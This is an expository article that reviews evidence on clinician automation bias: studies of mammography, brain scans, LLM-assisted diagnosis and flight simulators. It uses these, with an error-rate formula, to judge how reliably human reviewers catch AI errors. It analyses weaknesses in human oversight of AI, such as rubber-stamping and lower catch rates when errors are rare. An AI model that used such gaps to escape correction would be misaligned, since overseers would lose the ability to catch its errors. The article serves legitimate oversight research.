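# Clinician automation bias as evidence about the reliability of human oversight of AI

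## What human review of AI is meant to do, and why medicine is a test of it

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Usually, a person reviews the system's output before anyone acts on it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), an analysis in the medical journal *The BMJ*, describes a routine example. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid gland by ultrasound and sees a nodule that looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor follows the tool and it is wrong, the patient gets unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the doctor overrides the tool and it is right, a cancer goes untreated for longer and the doctor may be liable.

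Overriding the tool also takes more work than agreeing with it, because the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify the lack of a biopsy. A busy doctor therefore has some reason to agree even without any tendency to defer to machines.

Regulators still rely on this doctor. According to Toro-Tobon and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In a World Endoscopy Organization survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients also considered oversight by the endoscopist necessary.

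### Approving each decision, or watching and stepping in

In human-in-the-loop oversight, a person reviews an AI system's output and can reject it before it takes effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, it meant a user who had to prevent unintended harm, and in the debate over autonomous weapons, it meant someone who had to authorize consequential actions. In machine learning, it often meant a person whose labels and corrections helped train the model, which is not oversight.

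Even without the machine-learning sense, the phrase covers two different jobs, which Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish by what happens if the person does nothing. If the person is a "gate", the process cannot produce a decision without them. If the person is a "switch", the system carries on by default, and the person can block or change what it does. An older scale of automation levels includes both. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, and at level six it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. These are adjacent steps on the scale, but Baum and Laux consider the difference one of kind.

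The endocrinologist is a gate, assuming that nobody does a biopsy until a doctor orders one. A clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care is a switch, because the system ranks patients and raises alerts by itself, and the clinician can override its priorities or adjust its thresholds. Both roles have a known weakness. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving every decision gives the tightest control but is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Monitoring saves time but depends on vigilance, which fades.

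Baum and Laux reserve the term "overseer" for someone who stands outside the decision chain and is both prepared and empowered to intervene, so they would not apply it to someone who merely rubber-stamps decisions. They accept that an overseer may also be the person who approves each case. In medicine, one person usually has both roles, and people commonly call this oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, makes a related point in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated.

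So a person's presence in the process does little to show that oversight works. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity and judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They list three ways to reduce harm, each more demanding than the last: the person can take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, detect and override its errors, or rely on it selectively enough that person and machine together outperform either alone. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarizes a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen that names four things a person needs to do any of this: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene.

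### Automation bias and related failures

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s in research on cockpits. *Automation Bias*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A pilot who uses the cues this way reads the computer's message and no longer checks the gauges.

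This produces two kinds of mistake, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report to NASA. A commission error is following wrong advice from a machine. The endocrinologist makes one by ordering a biopsy of a harmless cyst because the tool flagged it. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the tool misses a cancerous nodule and the doctor does too.

Skitka had 80 students work through 100 events on a simple flight simulator. Half of them had an automated aid that reported events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to report six events that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed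 an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on their screen.

The students underestimated the aid, so an inflated opinion of it doesn't explain why they relied on it too much. They put its reliability at about 81% or 82%, when it was 94% both for announcing events and for giving correct instructions. People can distrust a machine when asked about it and still rely on it while they work.

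Professional pilots did something similar in simulated flights described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). When the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire, virtually all of them shut the engine down, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this line of research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that automation bias occurs in experts as well as novices.

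Reviewers can also make the opposite error, under-reliance, which is rejecting or ignoring machine advice that is right. One reason, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), is that people reject correct recommendations they do not understand. The harm can be serious. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes a case involving the US Navy's AEGIS weapons system in which a bias against the automation caused the damage. Under-reliance complicates any attempt to cure automation bias, because a doctor who becomes suspicious of every flag will order fewer needless biopsies but may also dismiss more real cancers.

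Deskilling is the loss, over months or years, of the ability to do a task unaided after doing it with a machine's help. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) gives the example of a radiologist who loses proficiency, or just confidence, in reading scans without algorithmic input. Deskilling matters more in oversight than in ordinary tool use because the reviewer needs that same ability to recognize when the tool is wrong.

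### The inference from clinicians to other reviewers

Most oversight rules rest on the assumption that a competent person overseeing an AI system will notice and correct its errors before they cause harm. AHRQ describes the clinician as the "final filter" and warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. Toro-Tobon and colleagues call the assumption fragile, but a great deal depends on it. Regulators and hospitals can vet a product before anyone uses it, but *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) points out that a large share of governance is left to the individual provider, who presumably knows the patient and can make sure the use is safe. The EU AI Act also relies on human overseers for high-risk systems well outside medicine.

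Clinicians are a good group on which to test the assumption because they have most of the qualities a rule-writer would want in a reviewer. They have years of training in the task the AI performs. They are accountable, and *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* notes that a physician might bear responsibility as the final decision-maker who was supposed to verify the output. They also have a strong motive to get the answer right, since patients suffer if they do not. A biopsy or a later scan can often confirm the right answer, so researchers can count errors that would be open to dispute in other fields. Someone who reviews an AI's hiring recommendations or welfare decisions may have few of these advantages.

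If clinicians often fail to catch an AI's errors, we cannot assume that reviewers in general will catch them. That assumption would need other support, such as a test of the particular reviewers with the particular system, or a safeguard that does not depend on the reviewer. The clinicians' failures would not show that human review is useless, or that every reviewer does as badly. Good results from clinicians would be weaker evidence about other reviewers than bad results, because the clinicians' success could be due to training and motivation that other reviewers lack.

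Clinicians are not the best case for human review in every respect. They review AI output while caring for patients, at what Toro-Tobon and colleagues call the limits of time and attention. A reviewer with no other duties might catch more errors, so failures caused purely by workload would be weak evidence about that reviewer. Accountability may also protect against errors less than the argument supposes. When Mosier and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable for their performance in an experiment, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this came from a post hoc analysis, and careful pilots may simply be the ones who feel accountable. If accountability does so little, clinicians are a less favorable case than they seem, though their training and motivation still count.

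### Two standards of success

Whether human review works depends on what it is compared with. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which physicians judged heart sounds with a failing AI. It proposes that oversight may count as a success if the person and AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone.

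The two standards can give opposite results, as in this invented example. Suppose a clinician alone is right in 80 cases out of 100, an AI alone in 90, and the two together in 85. Together they do better than the clinician alone but worse than the AI alone, so they pass the person-alone standard and fail the AI-alone standard. If the AI then degrades until it is right in only 60 cases, and the two together are right in 70, they pass the AI-alone standard but fail the person-alone standard, because the clinician alone would still be right in 80.

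The right standard depends on what the hospital would realistically do otherwise. A hospital that would let the AI run unattended should compare the clinician and AI together with the AI alone, while a hospital deciding whether to introduce the AI should compare them with its present clinicians working alone. Neither comparison isolates how well clinicians catch the AI's errors. If the AI is better than the clinician, the two together will outperform the clinician alone even when the clinician approves everything and catches no mistakes.

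Skitka's students come close to this. Those with the aid handled an average of 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.68 for those without it, so they passed the person-alone standard. The aid alone was right on 88. The students corrected between five and six of its twelve errors but made mistakes on about five of the 88 events it got right, so their review added almost nothing to the aid's accuracy.

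People working with AI tend to do better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two is better alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI in many fields. On average, the pairs outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the comparisons also included the AI alone, and in those the pairs did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations. Results varied widely between experiments. The same group's earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found the same pattern. It used "augmentation" for outperforming the person alone and "synergy" for outperforming both the person and the AI. When the person is the stronger of the two, a pair can fall short of synergy and still outperform the AI. In medicine, however, *Why are humans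 still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to those same systems on complex reasoning tasks, but cautions that such tasks cover only part of clinical practice.

Deskilling complicates the person-alone standard. If clinicians lose skill while they work with an AI, their unaided score falls and becomes easier for the clinician and AI together to match. A hospital that measured the unaided score only after several years of AI use could find that its review met the standard, even if the pair was doing worse than the clinicians had done alone before the AI arrived.

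## How much a human reviewer can add: the arithmetic

Skitka's students corrected nearly half of their aid's errors but added almost nothing to its accuracy, because they also changed some of its correct answers to wrong ones. A formula with three quantities shows how these two effects trade off in any yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a nodule needs a biopsy. The AI's error rate, e, is the share of cases it gets wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects. The wrong-override rate, w, is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer replaces with an error.

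A final decision can be wrong because the AI erred and the reviewer let the error through, which happens in e(1 − c) of all cases. It can also be wrong because the AI was right and the reviewer overrode it, which happens in (1 − e)w of cases. Adding the two gives:

error rate of the pair = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The AI alone errs at rate e, so review lowers the error rate only if c/w is greater than (1 − e)/e, the number of correct outputs the AI produces for each wrong one. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a correct output.

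### Why a better AI is harder to improve on

A hypothetical reviewer catches half of the AI's errors (c = 50%) and wrongly overrides one in twenty of its correct outputs (w = 5%), so the ratio c/w is 10. The table shows this reviewer's results on 1,000 cases with two AI systems.

| | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 100 | 10 |
| Errors left after review | 50 | 5 |
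| Correct outputs the reviewer spoils | 45 | 49.5 |
| Total errors of the pair | 95 | 54.5 |
| Break-even value of c/w | 9 | 99 |

With the first AI, the pair errs in 9.5% of cases, slightly better than the AI alone. With the second, it errs in 5.45%, more than five times the AI's own rate. The reviewer is equally good in both columns, but the better AI makes fewer errors for the reviewer to catch and produces more correct outputs to spoil. A reviewer who caught every error of the second AI would still have to spoil fewer than one in 99 of its correct outputs to improve on it.

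Real reviewers can make the results less accurate than the AI's alone. When the AI in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues was right in 90% of cases, the physicians working with it were right in 81%. Outside medicine, *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If they changed every rating they flagged, and every change to a wrong rating fixed it, review at those rates would raise accuracy only when the AI erred in more than about 18.5% of cases.

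Some models of oversight leave out w. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) assumes that the person either corrects the AI's error or accepts it, and never spoils a correct output, so review can do no harm however good the AI is. This simplification is safer when e is high. A w of 5% matters little if the AI errs in half of cases, but if it errs in only 1%, the reviewer spoils more outputs than there are errors to correct.

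The break-even condition compares the reviewed answers with those of the AI alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives an equivalent condition and adds a second one for outperforming the person alone. To meet the second condition, reviewers who see the AI's output must correct more of their own wrong answers than they change from right to wrong.

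The formula also treats every error as equally bad, though a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary biopsy. Suppose each error the reviewer removes would have done k times as much harm as each error the reviewer introduces. The break-even ratio then falls to (1 − e)/(ek), and review of the 1% AI does more good than harm if k is above 9.9. That trade-off could be reasonable in cancer screening if the AI's errors were mostly missed cancers and the reviewer's were mostly false alarms.

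### The two parts of the catch rate

To correct an AI's error, a reviewer usually has to know the right answer and then stick to it. Call the reviewer's unaided accuracy on the AI's errors h: how often the reviewer, working alone, would be right on the cases the AI gets wrong. Call the holding rate s: how often a reviewer whose own answer is right keeps it when the AI disagrees. Then, approximately:

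c ≈ h × s

If h is 0.7 and s is 0.6, c is 0.42. Out of 100 AI errors, the reviewer would have been right on 70 without the AI and keeps the right answer on 42 of those.

Deskilling lowers h and automation bias lowers s. A hospital that sees only a low catch rate cannot tell which caused it, so it may choose the wrong remedy. Practice without the AI might restore a lost skill, but it would do little for clinicians who already know the right answer and drop it in favor of the AI's.

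The approximation gives too low a catch rate for a study in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of colorectal lesions. They recorded their own diagnosis, saw the output of a real AI tool and then gave a final diagnosis. Campagner and colleagues sorted the decisions by whether the first answer, the AI and the final answer were right, which gives the same eight patterns that *Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, uses to measure misplaced reliance. The counts give an h of 0.52 and an s of 0.64, so the formula predicts a catch rate of 0.33, but the actual rate was 0.42.

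The difference comes from cases in which the endoscopist and the AI were both wrong at first but the endoscopist ended up right, perhaps after a second look. The exact formula is c = hs + (1 − h)r, where r is how often the endoscopist ends up right when both were wrong at first. Here r was about 0.18. In two other datasets, on knee scans and electrocardiograms, there was one such case each, so the simple product hs was almost exact.

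The product also assumes that the reviewer forms their own answer. A clinician who sees the AI's output first may never form one. In that setting, h describes what the clinician could have done, and a low s may mean that they never assessed the case independently.

Deference lowers w as well as c, since a reviewer who defers to the AI also gives up their own wrong answers. If the reviewer always defers, c and w are both zero and the pair is exactly as accurate as the AI. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers judge material such as deceptive statements and unsafe plans by AI agents, and took the most common answer of three people. When the workers saw candidate answers from an AI model, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items that model got wrong and rose by 7.3 percentage points on the items it got right. Shi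 and colleagues caution that the comparison does not establish cause. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an earlier experiment with a similar gain where the AI was right but no significant change where it was wrong.

### Hard cases and second reviewers

A doctor who is right in 90% of all cases is usually right in a smaller share (h) of the cases the AI gets wrong, because those cases are not a random sample. A blurred image or an unusual presentation can cause both the doctor and the AI to make a mistake.

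The endoscopists were right on 77% of all clips but on only 52% of those the AI got wrong. In all seven clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues analyzed, h was lower than the clinicians' average accuracy, by amounts ranging from about 32 percentage points for capsule endoscopy of the small bowel to less than one for spinal X-rays. Several of those studies used a simulated AI and the researchers decided where its errors fell, so the endoscopists' result with a real tool is better evidence. Shi and colleagues found a similar gap among people who had not seen the AI's answers, who were 62.5% accurate overall but 36.7% accurate on the AI's errors. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) found that physicians reading chest X-rays were also substantially less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong, even without its help.

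AI and radiologists miss some of the same cancers, but the overlap is far from total. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) tested two AI models on cancers that two radiologists had missed at screening. The models found 83% and 80% of them, compared with 90% and 87% of the cancers that screening had detected. A program in *AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening* outlined only 47% of the lesions that one of two radiologists had missed, but there were just 15 of these. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* found about as much overlap as chance would produce. The AI did poorly on seven of 30 cases and the radiologists on six, with only one case in common, but 30 cases are too few to rule out a moderate overlap.

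Engineers met the same problem in software. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Eckhardt and Lee had already explained that versions can fail together because some inputs are harder for everyone.

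Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure the overlap between clinicians' errors and the AI's before they adopt a tool, which takes many cases. In their invented example, clinicians err in 9.5% of cases, the AI in 7.5% and both together in 1.5%, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. That makes h 80%, compared with the clinicians' overall accuracy of 90.5%. They suggest rejecting a tool if the overlap is more than 1.2 times the independent rate. At these error rates, a tool whose errors were independent would pass the test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000.

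Correlated errors also limit what a second reviewer can add. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch mammograms that two radiologists read without knowing each other's opinion. The first reader found 616 of 866 known cancers, or 71%. At the same rate, the second reader would have found about 178 of the remaining 250, but they found 82, or 33%. Of those 250 cancers, 162 were discovered between screening rounds, and some of these may not have been visible on the mammogram at all, which would explain part of the shortfall.

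The second reader also recalled 530 women who did not have cancer. In the formula, another reviewer can raise w as well as c. If two copies of the invented reviewer check the AI with the 10% error rate, make their mistakes independently, and can each override it, they catch 75% of its errors but spoil 9.75% of its correct outputs. The final error rate rises to 11.3%, which is worse than with no review. If an override requires both to agree, the error rate falls to 7.7%, although they catch only a quarter of the AI's errors. That improvement is smaller if the two tend to spoil the same correct outputs.

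### When errors are rare

So far c has stayed fixed while the AI improved, but research on visual search suggests that c would fall. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing a target dropped from 50% to 1%.

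People in these experiments can still tell a target from a distractor, but they want more evidence before they report one, and they may also stop searching sooner. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift toward answering "absent", about 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable loss of the ability to discriminate. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest effects, a common sign of publication bias. The shift was also larger when people were told after every trial whether they had been right, and clinicians seldom get that feedback.

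The best clinical evidence that reviewers miss more when targets are rare comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service, where about 1% of cases then had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

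A reliable AI's mistakes are also rare, so the low-prevalence effect plausibly applies to people checking for them, though this has less direct support. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable, as the effect would predict. Even then, they detected fewer than people doing the task by hand. The case that a more accurate AI gets weaker checking is therefore strong for visual search, fairly good for radiologists looking for cancer, and suggestive for clinicians looking for an AI's errors.

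Two other findings suggest the same result. The experts in *EduPanel* flagged 55% of the largest planted errors but only 29% of the smallest, so c could drop if developers remove an AI's obvious mistakes first. How reviewers are paid may also matter. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, which builds on work by Bastani and Cachon, proves that if reviewers are paid only for the accuracy of the final output, the cost of keeping them checking grows without limit as the AI improves.

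Adding reviewers may not help when the cases they are looking for are rare, because rarity biases all the reviewers in the same direction. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of items were targets. Pooling more people's judgments did not reduce the misses, because most people made the same mistake.

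A reviewer who rarely suspects an error will also make fewer wrong overrides, so weaker checking need not make the pair less accurate. Suppose that with the 1% AI the invented reviewer's c falls from 50% to 30% and w from 5% to 1%. The pair's error rate drops from 5.45% to 1.69%, which is still worse than the AI alone. The share of AI errors that get through rises from 50% to 70%. W may not fall far enough for the pair to break even with the AI. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants.

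Evans and colleagues could not reproduce a 1% cancer rate in the laboratory because the radiologists would have had to read thousands of normal cases. Experimenters who study how doctors handle an AI's errors have the same difficulty, so they make the AI err often. In the heart-sound experiment, it was wrong in at least one case in ten. The catch rate measured under those conditions is probably higher than the same doctors would achieve with an AI that errs once in a hundred cases.

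## What clinicians do when the AI is wrong about a case

In recent experiments, the catch rate, c, ranges from about 20% among inexperienced radiologists reading mammograms to about 90% among senior trainees working from written reports. Other studies use different measures, such as the drop in a clinician's average score caused by wrong advice, so comparing them takes some arithmetic.

### How much wrong advice lowers accuracy

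Research on this question is older than today's AI. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed 74 studies from health care, aviation and other fields, and estimated that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This increase is relative, so if clinicians working alone would decide wrongly in 40% of such cases, wrong advice would raise that to about 50%. In the earlier formula, h would be 60% and c about 50%, so most clinicians who knew the right answer would still have given it.

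Some of the early evidence comes from ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer readings of electrocardiograms that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the false diagnosis in a quarter of cases, which implies that they caught about 75% of the errors. In 10% of cases, the patient received unnecessary drugs to treat the rhythm or prevent clots.

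In 2023 Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues published a larger experiment with more modern AI. It involved 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants (Medical Xpress, 2023). They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI and about 76% with a standard AI model. With a deliberately biased model, their accuracy fell to 61.7%. Adding a visual explanation of the biased model's prediction brought it to 63.9%, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

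The 61.7% averages over three diagnoses for each patient, and a biased prediction need not be wrong about all three, so the figure does not measure how often clinicians caught the model's errors. If the model was wrong about only one diagnosis, and the whole 11.3-point loss fell on that one, accuracy on it would have dropped by about 34 points. Two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so some of them may have had no reason to suspect the model.

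Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians who had learned about AI's weaknesses would still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, which took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations along with conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three assessors then scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

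Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given recommendations with the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This understates the effect on the cases that contained errors, because half of the cases in the second group had none. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points. But physicians who noticed a mistake might also have stopped trusting good advice on the other cases, and then the loss on the three cases would be smaller.

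The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how often physicians caught the errors. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with error-free advice and 76.1% in the group whose advice contained some errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both received correct advice, the second group was right on about 62% of the cases with errors. Using the adjusted gap of 18.3 percentage points lowers that estimate to about 54%.

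Even these figures include physicians who never saw the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the 28-point loss implies a loss of about 40 points among those who did.

The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap could be help the second group missed rather than harm it suffered. The missing help was probably small. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier randomized trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The Pakistani physicians' 20 hours of training did not prevent a substantial loss, but they all took the course, so their trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic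 Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial of a possible remedy.

### Whether experience protects clinicians

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. The radiologists received suggestions from a simulated AI as they rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast finding looks. According to Sánchez, the suggestions were right on the first ten cases and wrong on 12 of the next 40.

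Two more recent experiments also separated clinicians by experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was deliberately wrong for half of the readings.

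Each cell in the table gives a group's accuracy under the comparison condition, followed by the same group's accuracy when the AI was wrong, which is the catch rate.

| | Least experienced | In between | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, right suggestion → wrong suggestion (Dratsch and colleagues) | about 80% → 19.8% | about 80% → 24.8% | about 80% → 45.5% |
| Brain scans, no AI → AI false alarm (aneurysm study) | 63.3% → 23.3% | 60.0% → 46.7% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
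| Breast reports, right estimate → wrong estimate (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | 77.3% → 45.3% | | 90.7% → 89.3% |

Experience helped in all three experiments, but the most experienced groups still ranged from 45.5% to 89.3%. These groups were also small. The unchanged 63.3% for brain scans comes from 30 readings by three people, too few to show that expertise makes a reader immune to automation bias.

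On the mammograms, review did not improve the simulated AI's accuracy. The AI was wrong in 30% of the 40 cases, so to improve on it a radiologist had to be more than 2.3 times as likely to correct an error as to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Every group gave wrong ratings in about 20% of the cases where the AI was right. That makes the ratio c/w about 1.0 for the least experienced radiologists and 2.3 for the most experienced. By the formula, the least experienced would have been wrong in about 38% of all cases and the most experienced in about 30%, the same as the AI alone. Radiologists often disagree about neighboring BI-RADS categories, so some of the wrong ratings in cases where the AI was right would probably have occurred without any deference or distrust.

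The brain scans are more informative about why readers fail, because the same people also read the same scans without AI. The least experienced readers called 19 of 30 harmless scans unremarkable on their own, but only seven of 30 when the AI marked an aneurysm. By this count, their holding rate, s, was at most 37%. They could often recognize a harmless scan, but usually gave up that judgment when the AI disagreed. The true rate could be a little higher, because the readers used a graded scale and a rating just above the lowest may still have meant that they doubted the aneurysm.

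Like Skitka's students, the residents behaved in a way that didn't match their opinions. Their median confidence in the AI's estimate, on a five-point scale, was four when the estimate was right and two when it was wrong. The early-stage residents had more confidence in the wrong estimates, with a median of three, but still less than they had in the right ones. Yet they chose the correct management for only 12 of every 25 cancers when the AI wrongly suggested a lower risk, compared with 23 of 25 when its estimate was right.

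The senior residents' catch rate of 89.3% may be unusually high. The cases described the findings in words, so residents didn't have to find lesions on images, and those who knew the guidelines could often work out the right management from the text. The wrong estimates were also far off, by 33 to 80 percentage points. Because the patients were invented and had no biopsy results, Dusunceli Atman and colleagues had two radiologists decide the correct answers by consensus.

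These are mostly commission errors, but omission errors can be as serious. In an eye-tracking study reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. If they would have found 71% of those cancers without the AI's false reassurance, they still found at most 55% of the ones they would otherwise have detected. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Some may never have formed an opinion for the AI to overturn, in which case it would be hard to correct the problem by telling them to trust their own judgment.

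The most encouraging results come from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with an AI that was right on about 79% of cases. The physicians benefited from the AI whether it was right or wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, written after the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, calls the physicians' expertise a "firewall" and adds that medical students deferred more to wrong advice.

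But these physicians had little accuracy to lose, since without AI their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases. If h was near that level, a physician who never gave up a right answer would still have caught only about one in nine of the AI's errors, unless the AI's wrong answer somehow helped. The physicians also often failed to adopt the AI's right answers. With AI, their first diagnosis was correct in about 33% of cases, compared with 79% for the AI itself. Their resistance to its mistakes may therefore have been partly a general reluctance to put its diagnosis first. Accuracy that holds steady when the AI errs does not show that reviewers are catching its errors.

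### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

In all these experiments, clinicians had to recognize an error from the case itself. A doctor who uses the same system for months can also see what happens to the patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians use this information. For two experiments, they used an online survey platform to recruit 241 people who said they worked as doctors, and kept the 223 who passed attention checks. Each participant saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease and could treat them with an invented drug. An AI had labeled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the participant saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

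In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labeled highly sensitive. The 105 participants still gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They then rated how effective it was for each group from 0 to 100. The right answer for both groups was 50, the difference between 70% and 20%, but the average ratings were 69.5 for the patients labeled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

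At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labeled highly sensitive would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 labeled less sensitive. Following the false labels would therefore lead to about five fewer recoveries per participant.

In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 participants gave it to 78% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating for both was zero.

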